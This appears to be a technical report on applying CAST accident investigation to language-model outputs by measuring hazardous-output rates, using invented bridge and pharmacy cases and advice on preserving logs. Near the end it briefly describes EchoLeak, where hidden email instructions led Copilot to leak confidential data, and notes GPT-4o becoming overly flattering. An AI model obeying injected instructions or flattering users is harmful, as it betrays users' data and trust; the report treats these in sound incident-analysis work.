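# Analyzing a Language Model's Hazardous Output as a Propensity in CAST Investigations

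## What CAST asks and how a language model produces an output

Causal Analysis based on System Theory, or CAST, is a method for investigating accidents and other losses. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it for systems in which machines, software, people and organizations interact. Investigators have applied it to a plane crash, a chemical plant explosion and errors in hospitals. They work out who or what was supposed to keep the system safe, what each did, and why that made sense at the time.

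A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, makes it harder to say what a component "did". The program computes probabilities for possible continuations of a text and picks among them partly at random. The same question can therefore get a safe answer one time and a dangerous one the next, with nothing else changed, and an investigator who asks it again may never see the dangerous answer. One solution is to study how often the model produces answers of that kind. Published CAST work covers human operators, managers, conventional software and, lately, machine-learning models, but it appears to offer no guidance for a component that samples its output. This report takes the control loop, the unsafe control action and the five steps of an investigation from the published method, and adds the vocabulary of rates.

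### Safety as a control problem

CAST is based on the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which Leveson introduced in 2004. An accident model is a set of assumptions about how accidents happen. Older models describe an accident as a chain of events in which one failure, such as a broken part or a person's slip, sets off the next. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026), the current statement of STAMP, instead attributes losses to inadequate control of a system's behavior. In this model, broken parts are one of several ways to lose control, and risk depends on how well the controls enforce limits on behavior rather than on the probability of failure.

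The Mars Polar Lander shows the difference. Leveson and Thomas (2018) use it in their handbook for STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the companion method for finding hazards before any loss. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensitive sensors in the legs. The sensors also produced a false touchdown signal when the legs unfolded. That noise was normal, but the software requirements did not mention it, and the program shut the engines down while the craft was still 40 meters up. An investigation that looked for a broken part would not find one.

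STAMP describes such a system as a feedback loop. A *controller*, which may be a person or a program, issues *control actions* to a controlled process. *Feedback* from the process updates the controller's *process model*, which represents the state of the process. The literature calls the contents of this model "beliefs", even when they are only a few variables in a program. A control algorithm uses the process model to choose the next action. For example, an airliner's Brake System Control Unit (BSCU) is a computer that must pulse the brakes when the wheels skid. Its process model must therefore include whether the aircraft is skidding, which the BSCU can determine from wheel-speed feedback. The loop can go wrong at any point. A sensor may give a bad reading, a designer may leave out a necessary signal, or the control algorithm may be wrong. On the Polar Lander, the process model wrongly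 indicated that the craft was on the ground.

Control loops are stacked in levels. The flight crew controls the BSCU, air traffic control instructs the crew, and an airline and a regulator are higher up. The *control structure* is a map of all these controllers, with commands running down and feedback running up. It shows authority but does not assume obedience, since a pilot may disregard an instruction, sometimes for good reason. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that an AI system can be either the controller or the thing controlled, and that it can operate exactly as its training shaped it and still lead to a hazard. A chatbot is often both at once. It advises a user, who is free to ignore it, while the company that runs it tries to steer it with written instructions.

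### Losses, hazards and unsafe control actions

A CAST investigation uses four terms from STPA. A *loss* is harm to something that stakeholders value and are unwilling to give up, such as a life, an aircraft, a mission, or a reputation. A *hazard* is a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. Leveson and Thomas separate the two because engineers can control hazards but not losses. For example, a nuclear plant's designers can influence the release of radioactive material but not the wind direction. A *safety constraint* is a condition the system must satisfy to avoid a hazard, and analysts usually derive it by inverting the hazard. In the handbook's braking example, one hazard is deceleration after the aircraft has passed V1, the speed beyond which the crew is committed to taking off. The constraint is that the aircraft must not decelerate after V1.

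An *unsafe control action* (UCA) is a control action that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. Withholding an action can also be a UCA. The handbook illustrates the four types of UCA with Autobrake, the BSCU function that brakes automatically on landing or when the crew abandons a takeoff.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example with Autobrake |
|---|---|
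| Not providing the action leads to a hazard | Autobrake does not brake during the landing roll, although the crew has armed it |
| Providing the action leads to a hazard | Autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff |
| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Autobrake starts braking too long after touchdown |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | Autobrake lets go before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed |

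Leveson and Thomas describe the list, which has subdivisions, as provably complete. The second type, for example, includes braking that is too weak or stronger on one side than the other. The fourth type applies only to actions that have a duration, not to one-off commands.

A written UCA has five parts. In "BSCU Autobrake provides Brake command during a normal takeoff [H-4.3]", the source is BSCU Autobrake, the type is "provides", the control action is the Brake command, the context is the normal takeoff, and the bracket links to a hazard on the analyst's numbered list. The context specifies when the action is unsafe. Braking is an intended function, and designers would never have included an action that was unsafe in every context.

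Beginners tend to make two mistakes when writing the context. One is to replace it with the outcome, as in "provides Brake command resulting in a collision", which omits the circumstances an engineer would have to guard against. The other is to include the controller's mistaken belief, as in "when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing". The context should state the actual conditions, because the mistaken belief is a cause of the UCA and the analyst looks for causes later. A UCA does not have to end in an accident. The crew may notice the braking at once and switch the unit off, but the analyst still lists the action because STPA assumes the worst case.

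### The five steps of a CAST investigation

STPA looks ahead and names a *type* of action. The sentence about Autobrake covers any normal takeoff by any aircraft with that unit, including takeoffs that never happen. CAST looks back, and its investigators want an action that somebody or something took. Wong and Pawlicki (2025), in *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, set out its five steps:

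1. Assemble basic information: the events close to the loss, and the first questions they raise.
2. Model the safety control structure: the decision makers who had a bearing on the incident, and how they interacted.
3. Analyze each component for its contribution, starting with the physical equipment and working upward.
4. Identify flaws in the control structure as a whole, such as a pattern that affects several components at once.
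5. Create an improvement program, with recommendations, a plan for carrying them out, and long-term monitoring.

Most of the explanation comes from the third step. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* lists four things for the investigator to record about each component: its safety responsibilities, the unsafe control actions "that occurred", the contextual reasons for them, and the flaws in the process model. The course slides work through an analysis by Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot, of Comair Flight 5191, which crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006 after taking off from the wrong runway. Nothing on the aircraft had failed, but the runway was too short for it.

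The flight crew's responsibilities included taxiing to the intended runway and taking off from it. Their unsafe actions were taxiing to runway 26 instead of continuing to runway 22, and not checking the runway heading against the compass. Their process model was that they were on runway 22 and that the runway lights would be out. The context makes their error much easier to understand. It was dark, the crew was short of sleep, the two runways looked alike from where the aircraft stood, nobody had told them that the taxi route differed from their airport diagram, and the airline had no procedure for the compass check.

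Each answer leads the investigator up a level. The tower controller cleared the flight for takeoff believing it was at the right runway, when it was waiting at the wrong one. The controller was covering both tower and radar alone because the facility had not staffed the two jobs separately, and its managers had asked for more staff without success. By this point the crew's mistake is one of many findings. Wong and Pawlicki note that CAST analysts also avoid phrases like "failure to" because they assign blame without explaining anything.

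At least one worked example of CAST involves an AI system. In *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, Walsh and Schulker (2025) applied the five steps to a hospital risk-scoring model. The model scored patients for a program of extra care, and those above the 97th percentile got in automatically. Its developers had trained it to predict insurance claims as a stand-in for medical need. Some groups of patients use less care than they need, so the model scored them too low, and Black patients in the program were markedly sicker than white patients in it. For the algorithm, Walsh and Schulker record a responsibility (assign patients with complex needs to the program), a role in the loss (it did not assign them) and a reason (it was in effect predicting claims). They do the same for the doctors, administrators and engineers, all of whom lacked feedback on how the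 model performed in use.

The unsafe action in that analysis is already a pattern across many patients rather than a single dated event like the turn onto runway 26. But a scoring model of this kind usually gives the same score each time it gets the same record, so an investigator can reproduce the action by feeding the record in again. A language model may not produce the same output when given the same input again.

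### How a language model draws its output

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its *context* is everything it received before it answered, including the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation, any stored memory, retrieved documents and tool results. From this context, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of 300 tokens takes 300 draws, and an early draw can change all the text that follows.

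Suppose a driver asks a travel assistant about a bridge that is closed. The reply so far reads "The bridge is", and the next token will be "closed" with probability 0.70, "open" with probability 0.20 or "icy" with probability 0.10. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.70 gives "closed", a number from 0.70 up to 0.90 gives "open", and anything higher gives "icy".

A setting called *temperature* changes the odds. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the token's probability is

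$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 makes the most probable token more likely to be chosen, while one above 1 gives less probable tokens a better chance. At zero the software always takes the most probable token, though in practice replies to the same prompt can still differ.

"Open" would send the driver onto the bridge. "Icy" might too, depending on what follows. Say the reply continues "but passable" half the time and "and shut" the other half, and treat each continuation as a single token. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities along the way, so "icy but passable" has a probability of 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05. Adding the 0.20 for "open" gives a 0.25 chance of a reply that puts the driver in danger. Here is the same sum at three temperatures (the even split after "icy" stays even at all of them):

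| | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "closed" | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| "open" | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| "icy" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| All dangerous replies | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

The bottom row shows the model's *propensity*, which is the probability that a given model version produces the hazardous output in a given context with given settings. The definition includes all three conditions because changing even one can change the probability. In the table, the model and the driver's question stay the same, but changing a single setting raises the probability from 8 percent to 38 percent.

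Nobody can calculate a propensity this way for a real reply, because dangerous advice can be worded in too many ways to add up all their probabilities. Investigators can instead run the same context many times and have a *judge*, either a person or another model, decide which outputs are hazardous. The *measured rate* is the share of outputs judged hazardous. If 22 replies out of 100 at temperature 1 send the driver onto the bridge, the measured rate is 22 percent. The propensity is still 25 percent, and the difference is due to chance.

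Different users also bring different contexts. The *deployment rate* is the propensity averaged over the contexts that occur in real use, weighted by how often each occurs. If nine conversations in ten include an official closure notice, which lowers the propensity to 1 percent, and the rest stay at 25 percent, the deployment rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 25, or 3.4 percent. If a driver's conversation had no notice, someone investigating that driver's accident will start from the 25 percent. The company that runs the assistant needs the 3.4 percent to work out how many other drivers got the same advice.

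### The pharmacy case

The following invented case illustrates the steps of an investigation. A pharmacy chain, the *deployer*, builds a chat assistant for its customers on a language model that another company, the *developer*, trains and serves. A customer who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take as well. The assistant answers that it is, although the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, and the customer ends up in the hospital. The loss is the injury to the customer, and the hazard is advice that a dangerous drug combination is safe. The text of the conversation survives, but the chain did not store the medicine leaflet text that the assistant retrieved before answering. The chain reached the model through an *alias*, a name that the developer can point at a new *snapshot*, or fixed version of the model. A week after the incident,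 the developer pointed the alias at a different snapshot.

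## Deciding whether to analyze the output or its rate

The pharmacy chain has a transcript in which its assistant tells a customer that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. An investigator who follows the CAST steps exactly would record that answer as the assistant's unsafe control action and look for the reasons behind it. The investigator could instead treat the answer as one sample of something the assistant does at a certain rate, and look for the reasons behind that rate. The arguments for analyzing the rate follow from how a model samples its text, while the objections come mostly from STAMP and the philosophy of probability.

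### What a single answer can show

The exact wording of a harmful reply is mostly chance, though it can look important because an incident report is likely to quote it word for word. Suppose the software drew each token of a 300-token reply with a probability of 0.9. The probability of the whole reply is then 0.9 to the 300th power, or about 2 in 100 trillion. A correct reply of the same length could be just as improbable, so this figure doesn't measure how likely the dangerous advice was. A huge number of differently worded replies could have given the same advice, and their probabilities might add up to 25 percent or to one in a million.

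For the same reason, a company achieves almost nothing by blocking the exact text that caused the trouble. Let $H$ be the total probability of all hazardous replies in a context, and $h$ the probability of the blocked one. If the software rejects that reply and draws again, the propensity becomes

$$\frac{H-h}{1-h}$$

The travel assistant in the bridge example had a propensity of 25 percent. If the blocked reply had a probability of 2 in 100 trillion, blocking it lowers the propensity by less than that. The MIT OpenCourseWare slides on CAST compare this kind of repair to a game of "whack a mole", in which people fix symptoms but not the process that led to them. A broader filter, such as one that catches every reply containing "the bridge is open", would lower the propensity more, but the company would have to measure the rate with the filter in place to find out how much.

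The number of requests also affects whether to analyze the output or its rate. A propensity of 1 in 100,000 might be negligible in a person, since a pharmacist who answers 50 questions a day, 250 days a year, takes eight years to answer 100,000. At the same rate, an assistant that handles a million requests a day gives about ten hazardous answers a day. If the answers are independent, a day without any occurs about once in 60 years. An investigator who explains only the answer that put somebody in the hospital leaves about nine others from the same day unexplained.

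After an incident, somebody will probably type the question in again, and they may wrongly conclude from a correct answer that the customer misremembered or that the fault has gone away. The travel assistant gives a safe answer three times in four when its propensity is 25 percent, and 99 times in 100 when its propensity is 1 percent, so one safe answer barely helps to tell these apart. The incident itself is no better as a measurement. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* points out, a coin tossed exactly once lands heads either all of the time or none of it, whatever its bias. The incident also isn't a random sample of the assistant's answers, since the investigator is only reading this conversation because it went wrong.

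### Neither worn-out hardware nor conventional software

According to Leveson, hardware wears out and breaks at random, so engineers estimate how often it fails and add spares. She writes that software, which does not wear out, leads to losses when it does exactly what its developers intended and that behavior is unsafe in the surrounding system, usually because of an error in the requirements. Leveson and Thomas add that analysts can work out the probability of a failure only if it is stochastic, and that software and people are not stochastic. They call something stochastic if a probability distribution can describe it, so that analysts can study its average behavior but may not be able to predict it precisely.

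A language model that samples its output meets this definition more literally than any valve does, because the software computes a distribution and then draws from it. But nothing has broken when it gives dangerous advice, and an identical replacement would have the same propensity. The account of software fits only partly. The sampling code does what its programmers specified, but nobody specified the advice about the bridge or its 25 percent probability, which came from training. An analyst could fairly call the missing safety constraint a flaw in the requirements, but a conventional program with such a flaw normally repeats its mistake whenever it gets the same inputs. The Mars Polar Lander's software would have shut down the engines every time it received that false signal in that state. The travel assistant, by contrast, sends one driver in four onto the bridge and gives the rest a safe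 answer.

The investigator therefore has to count like a reliability engineer and look for causes like a software engineer. Counting alone can go badly wrong. Suppose the travel company has the model answer every question twice and withholds the reply if only one of the two answers is dangerous. The deployment rate was 3.4 percent. An engineer who treats the two draws as independent would expect both to be dangerous in 0.034 × 0.034, or 0.12 percent, of conversations. But the two draws share a context. Nine conversations in ten have a propensity of 1 percent and the tenth has one of 25 percent, so the true figure is

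$$0.9 \times 0.01^2 + 0.1 \times 0.25^2 \approx 0.0063$$

or 0.63 percent, which is more than five times the estimate.

*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) makes the same complaint about conventional risk calculations. At the time of the chemical disaster at Bhopal, India, the vent scrubber, flare tower, water spouts and refrigeration unit were all out of operation. These outages were related to engineering and management decisions with common causes. A calculation that treated them as independent would have made the combination look too unlikely to consider.

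### Probability and worst cases in STAMP

STAMP defines risk by how effective the controls are, so someone who accepts this definition may see rate analysis as a return to the thinking Leveson set out to replace. *Engineering a Safer World* gives good reason for this distrust in its account of an Air Force system with a relief valve and a backup valve. A risk assessment had correctly found that the two were unlikely to fail together. But the indicator light only showed that power had reached the relief valve, not that the valve had opened. One day the relief valve stayed shut while the light came on, so the operator did not use the backup, and there was an explosion. Nobody had estimated the probability of the wiring error, and Leveson argues that anyone who had spotted it should have corrected it instead. More generally, engineers who know enough about a design flaw to measure it would do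 better to fix it.

Leveson, in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), adds that nobody can predict likelihood with any accuracy, because new systems differ from old ones and people change how they use them. She describes a naval vessel that went into service based on its official risk assessment, while those in charge ignored the results of an STPA. Within two months the vessel collided with a nuclear submarine, apparently in one of the ways that analysis had identified.

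These criticisms apply mainly to probabilities that analysts carry over from older systems or guess. With a language model, a company can instead estimate the probability by running the model thousands of times and counting the dangerous answers. It can do this without knowing what the flaw is, because the judge only has to recognize a dangerous answer, not explain it. After engineers make a fix, they have to count again to see whether it worked.

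A rate can also measure the strength of a control, which is what Leveson's 2019 article bases likelihood on. The article suggests ranking potential controls from strongest to weakest, starting with designs that eliminate a cause, followed by designs that reduce or control it, ways of detecting and mitigating it, and finally training and procedures. In the bridge example, the official closure notice is a control that lowers the propensity from 25 percent to 1 percent, and the difference is a measure of its strength. An instruction in the system prompt is much like a procedure, the weakest kind of control in this ranking, but we would have to compare the rates with and without it to learn how weak it is.

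The objection is partly right. An investigator who finds that an assistant errs once in 100,000 answers might stop there and never notice that no pharmacist reads the answers. The rate is also specific to one model version and one mix of users, so Leveson's warning about changing conditions applies to any forecast based on it.

Because STPA assumes the worst case, Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to list an unsafe control action even where a safeguard exists. By the same logic, analysts should not take dangerous advice off the list because its rate is low. But worst-case reasoning alone gives little guidance about a sampled model. The temperature formula gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the software discards the improbable ones, the model could produce any text in any context, and a list of everything it might say would never end. Analysts already look for ways to rank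 unsafe control actions in more conventional systems. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025), which notes that others have applied STPA to language models, ranks them for electric vertical-takeoff aircraft. For a language model, the rate could help to order the list, together with the severity of the harm.

### The injured person and the reference class

The customer in the hospital could object that a rate describes thousands of conversations they never had, when they deserve to know what information the assistant had, what it told them, and why nobody caught the mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the mathematician Richard von Mises even claimed that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to a single person.

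The objection is right about priorities, and an investigator should not give a percentage instead of an explanation, but the explanation should include the rate. The customer could reasonably ask whether the assistant tells most people on warfarin the same thing or only one in 100,000. If the output was that rare, chance is part of the reason this customer received it, and an explanation that left chance out would mislead them.

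Philosophers who take propensities to be real disagree about what has them. In 1910, Charles Peirce attributed a die's propensity to the die itself, while in 1957 Karl Popper attributed it to the whole repeatable arrangement for throwing the die. Popper's version suits a language model better, since changing the temperature alone changed the travel assistant's propensity.

This still leaves open how finely to describe the arrangement, which philosophers call the *reference class problem*. The chance of living to 80 may differ for men, non-smokers and philosophy professors, and the same person can be all three. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* discusses a doctor who thinks a patient has a 10 percent chance of a stroke within five years. It is hard to decide which facts about the patient should affect that figure. According to the philosopher Alan Hájek, the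 problem arises under any interpretation of probability, so an investigator cannot avoid it by choosing a different definition of probability.

The same problem applies to the driver at the bridge, whose risk is 3.4 percent among all users and 25 percent among those without a closure notice. If the calculation also includes the random numbers that the software drew, the risk is 100 percent, because those numbers determined the reply.

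The choice of description is easier with a language model than with a patient. With the version and settings fixed, the model computes its probabilities from the context, so a user's age or health makes no difference unless something in the context reflects it. The full context is therefore a natural place for the description to stop. Adding the random numbers would not help an engineer make the next conversation safer. Albert, in *The propensity theory*, also considers the purpose of the figure, and proposes to solve the problem with causal models and a decision-theoretic perspective. In an investigation, the decision at hand usually settles which description to use. The choice is harder when part of the context is missing. Without the leaflet text, the pharmacy investigator cannot give one figure for the customer's conversation and has to state which possible contexts each figure covers.

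### The comparison with human operators

Human behavior also varies, and the Comair crew might have found the right runway on another night. Yet CAST investigators explain a crew's action by its circumstances; they do not estimate the probability that a crew will take the wrong runway. Leveson calls operator behavior a product of its environment. *The Field Guide* (2017), an introduction to human error by the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, likewise warns against looking for the explanation in the mind alone.

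Leveson's analysis of the Shell chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands, which exploded during a restart in 2014, shows how much an investigation can explain without a rate. The operators increased the heat when it was already too high. They had no training in starting up the plant, and the automatic control system, which was set up for normal operation, gave them little or no help. They thought the reactor was starting too slowly because they had no indication of how fast the temperature was rising. Like the designers, they believed that the liquid they were heating could not react with the catalyst. These facts make the decision to add heat easy to understand, and knowing how often other operators would have done the same would add little.

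Context also explains much of a language model's behavior. The missing closure notice explains why the travel assistant's propensity to give a dangerous answer was 25 percent rather than 1 percent. It does not explain why this driver got a dangerous answer when three in four drivers with an identical conversation would not have. The same gap exists in the human case, but investigators cannot study it because they cannot erase a crew's memory of the accident and send the crew back to the taxiway a hundred times. They can do something close to that with a model if the developer still has the model version and the deployer kept the context.

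Another difference is that investigators can ask a surviving operator what they believed, but a model asked to explain itself produces another sampled text, which may not describe how it arrived at the earlier one. A single model version may also be answering thousands of people at once, whereas a pilot flies one aircraft at a time.

A CAST practitioner could still object that the method already looks past the event. Leveson sorts causes into three levels. The events are usually unique to one accident, the conditions that directly produced them may recur in several, and the systemic factors behind those conditions affect many losses across a company or an industry. At Moerdijk, the composition of the catalyst had changed since tests showed it to be safe, and nobody had repeated the tests. The change had already led to similar incidents at other Shell sites, where special conditions prevented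 an explosion. An investigator who looks for earlier incidents like these will look beyond one transcript, and Walsh and Schulker's analysis of the hospital algorithm examined a pattern from the start.

An investigator doesn't need a rate to discover that the pharmacy chain did not store the leaflet text, and findings of that kind may turn out to matter most. But the rate can change what the investigator recommends. If the assistant gives the dangerous answer nearly every time it retrieves a certain leaflet, the chain should correct the leaflet. If it gives that answer once in 100,000 conversations with no visible trigger, correcting any one document will not help, and the chain needs something that checks answers before customers see them. The transcript of the incident could look the same in both cases. Rate analysis therefore adds to the third CAST step, for one component, and has some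 use in the fifth, when the company monitors whether its improvements worked. The rest of the method can stay as it is.

### Choosing what to analyze

Analyzing the event alone is enough when almost every rerun in the same context would produce the hazardous output. This could happen if the retrieved leaflet stated that the combination was safe and the assistant repeated it. Sampling hardly matters in such a case, so the investigator can treat the model like the hospital's scoring algorithm. The company still has to search its records to find out how many other conversations used the same leaflet.

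If no particular case needs explaining, the investigator can work from the rate alone. For example, a deployer might find hazardous answers in a routine check before it knows of any injury, or might want to know whether a new model version is safer than the old one. In these cases, individual transcripts are useful as examples and for finding what the hazardous answers have in common.

Many serious incidents will call for both analyses, because the output harmed someone, it was not near certain, and the system is still answering other people. The investigator should reconstruct the event first, then estimate the propensity in that context, and then the deployment rate. The pharmacy case needs both for now, because other customers are presumably asking similar questions, and without the leaflet text nobody can tell whether the answer was near certain or rare. If the chain recovers the text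 and finds an error in it that accounts for the answer, the investigator can drop most of the work on rates. An investigator who is unsure should prepare for both analyses, since it may be impossible to start a rate estimate once the context or the model version is gone.

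## Preserving the record and handling context that was never logged

A propensity belongs to a particular model version, context and set of settings, so an investigator has to recover all three before estimating it. Some of these records stay in a company's code repository for years, but others disappear when a session ends. The investigator therefore starts by asking the deployer to suspend automatic deletion and sending written hold requests to the developer, any company whose tools the assistant used, and the cloud company if the deployer reached the model through one. For example, when a deployer uses certain Anthropic models through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the cloud company keeps the retained data, so a request sent only to Anthropic would not preserve it.

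Routine tidying can destroy as much evidence as a retention limit. According to Anthropic's *Custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*, when an organization saves a shorter retention period, everything older than the new limit is immediately scheduled for permanent deletion. An administrator who tightens the setting out of caution after an incident could destroy the evidence. Repairs can also erase it, since staff may rewrite the system prompt the same afternoon or correct a leaflet without keeping the old version. A deployer shouldn't leave a dangerous assistant running to protect the record, but it can usually switch the feature off, copy everything, and then make the repair.

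### What to secure, and in what order

The table starts with the two records that help investigators find or interpret the others, then lists the rest roughly in order of how soon they tend to disappear. An investigator may have to change the order for a particular system.

| | Record | What it settles | How companies lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Timestamps and request identifiers | Which records belong to this conversation, and which prompt, documents and software were live at the time | Each system deletes its logs on its own schedule |
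| 2 | Model identifier returned with the reply | Which model version to test | The deployer logs only the alias |
| 3 | Tool calls and results | What the assistant looked up or did, and what came back | Another company holds them, or a temporary workspace expires |
| 4 | Retrieved text | Whether the model received the right information | Somebody updates the document or rebuilds the search index |
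| 5 | Memory | Which facts from earlier conversations the model received | Later conversations overwrite it |
| 6 | Full conversation | What the user asked, in what words, and after which earlier turns | The retention period ends, or the user deletes the chat |
| 7 | Reasoning trace | What the model wrote as working before it answered | The developer does not release it, or nobody stores it |
| 8 | Filter decisions | Whether a safeguard checked the reply, and whether it altered it | The deployer logs only the replies it blocked |
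| 9 | System prompt | What the deployer told the model to do | Staff edit it without keeping the old version |
| 10 | Sampling settings | The temperature and other settings that change the odds | A software update changes a default |

Five of these records (tool results, retrieved text, memory, conversation and system prompt) make up the context. The deployer's software joins them into one text, and a different order or a missing heading could change the probabilities. If the deployer logged the complete request it sent to the model, that one record can replace all five, unless the developer's servers added something, such as a stored conversation or web search results.

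An investigator also needs an unredacted copy, under restricted access, because a transcript with the names and medicines blacked out is a different context from the one the model received. Without the filter decisions, the investigator could measure the wrong text, because a filter may have rewritten the model's reply before the customer read it.

### What each record can reveal

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, link records like these to the causes they can reveal. Their framework is for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, but most of it applies equally to a chatbot that searches documents before it answers. It has three kinds of cause:

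- *System factors* come from how companies built the system, and stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the code that assembles the model's inputs and connects it to tools.
- *Contextual factors* belong to the particular use, such as a vague request, a tool that is unavailable, or information that is missing, wrong or malicious.
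- *Cognitive errors* are flaws in what the system does with its inputs. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose a bad course of action, or carry out a good one badly. The label describes visible behavior and does not assume a humanlike mind.

| Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes | No | No |
| User prompts and external information | No | Yes | No |
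| Logs from the scaffolding | Yes | No | No |
| Reasoning traces, replies and actions, timestamps and identifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System documentation, change logs and code | Yes | No | No |
| Settings and version; access to the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Information about tools | No | Yes | No |

Settings, version and model access are marked "yes" everywhere because they let an investigator reconstruct the incident. Change logs have a narrower use, but an investigator can use them to settle questions that no transcript could. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model overly flattering. OpenAI said that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem.

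An investigator may still need a record that the table marks "no". The table gives retrieved text no role in identifying cognitive errors, but in the pharmacy case the investigator needs that text to determine whether there was one, because the reply would look the same whether or not the search supplied the leaflet on drug interactions. If the search supplied it and the assistant still called ibuprofen safe, the assistant overlooked or misread the warning. If the search missed it, the main cause is contextual, although the assistant also drew a conclusion from too little information when it could have sent the customer to a pharmacist.

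A reasoning trace might help tell these apart, since it could include a mention of the leaflet. But Ezell and colleagues warn that traces do not always match the reasoning that produced the answer.

Ezell and colleagues also use EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show what an outsider can and cannot learn without these records. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data. An outsider could tell from public advisories that Copilot's scaffolding had not caught the malicious email, but not whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The two faults would need different fixes.

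The framework describes incidents as the result of a chain of causes, a model that STAMP rejects. A CAST investigator can still use its lists of records without adopting that model. System factors lead to the developer and the deployer, which are controllers higher in the control structure. Contextual factors often point to faulty feedback, and many cognitive errors resemble flaws in the assistant's process model.

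### Why the context is often missing

Many investigations will start from a screenshot. It shows what fitted on the customer's screen, usually without the earlier turns, and it cannot show the system prompt, the memory or the retrieved text. The investigator needs logs to recover that context, and has little time to obtain them under the developers' published terms as of late 2026.

| Where the data is | How long it lasts |
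|---|---|
| OpenAI's logs for detecting abuse | Up to 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties and preventing harm |
| Replies stored through OpenAI's Responses interface | At least 30 days by default |
| Conversations stored with OpenAI | Until the customer deletes them |
| Anthropic's interface for developers, most models | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic's "Covered Models" | At least 30 days, followed by automatic deletion |
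| Content that Anthropic's safety systems flag | Up to 2 years |
| Either company under a zero-retention contract | With some exceptions, no stored prompts or replies |

The OpenAI figures come from OpenAI's guide to data controls, and the basic Anthropic ones from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*. Anthropic keeps text from most of its models for "up to" 30 days, so it may be gone well before then. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the exceptions, including Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic considers capable enough to need monitoring across many requests. Text from those models is kept for "at least" 30 days, so it should still exist on day 29. Anthropic also keeps data attached to feedback for five years, so it's worth asking whether anyone at the deployer sent in a bug report about the answer.

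Under a zero-retention contract, the developer keeps no copy of prompts and replies after answering. According to *API and data retention*, Anthropic makes exceptions for legal requirements and for content that its safety systems flag, and it normally refuses such contracts for Covered Models. A pharmacy chain has good reasons to want such a contract, because its customers write about their illnesses and medicines. But the deployer's own logs are then the only record, and a deployer that is careful about privacy may keep few of them. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that logging user data remains a privacy concern even when organizations replace names with codes. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep complete logs for a short default period, and for longer in settings where incidents are more likely or more severe.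 Questions about combining medicines would be an obvious candidate for the longer period.

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that when an assistant calls another company's service, that service's retention policy applies to whatever the assistant sent. OpenAI deletes the contents of its hosted containers, the temporary workspaces in which a model runs code, when they expire. A deployer that uses Anthropic's memory tool stores the memory itself and decides how long to keep it, so the investigator should ask the deployer for it.

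### Reporting deadlines and the EU AI Act

A legal duty to keep logs would solve part of the problem, and the EU's AI Act contains one. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically and the companies responsible for them to keep the logs for at least six months. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed these duties. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices.

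The amendment did not postpone Article 73, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date for Article 73. It is less clear whether the article binds anyone yet, because the amendment postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Sidhu and colleagues give deadlines of 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious incidents.

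These deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of the incident, but a 30-day retention period runs from the conversation, so a company could meet every deadline after the logs have been deleted. The logs will still exist when a 15-day injury report is due only if the company hears of the injury within 15 days of the conversation, or within 20 days for a death. A hospitalized customer may not complain that quickly, and automated monitoring may not detect the problem first. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

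The pharmacy chain may have no such duty. Its assistant doesn't closely resemble any of the high-risk uses in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, such as robot-assisted surgery and exam scoring. It might still qualify as high-risk if the law treated it as a medical device. The amendment also lets the AI Office, the EU's central AI regulator, order companies to retain data, but this power mainly covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying model and systems that are part of very large online platforms. The chain built its assistant on another company's model, so an order to retain data would probably have to come from a national authority.

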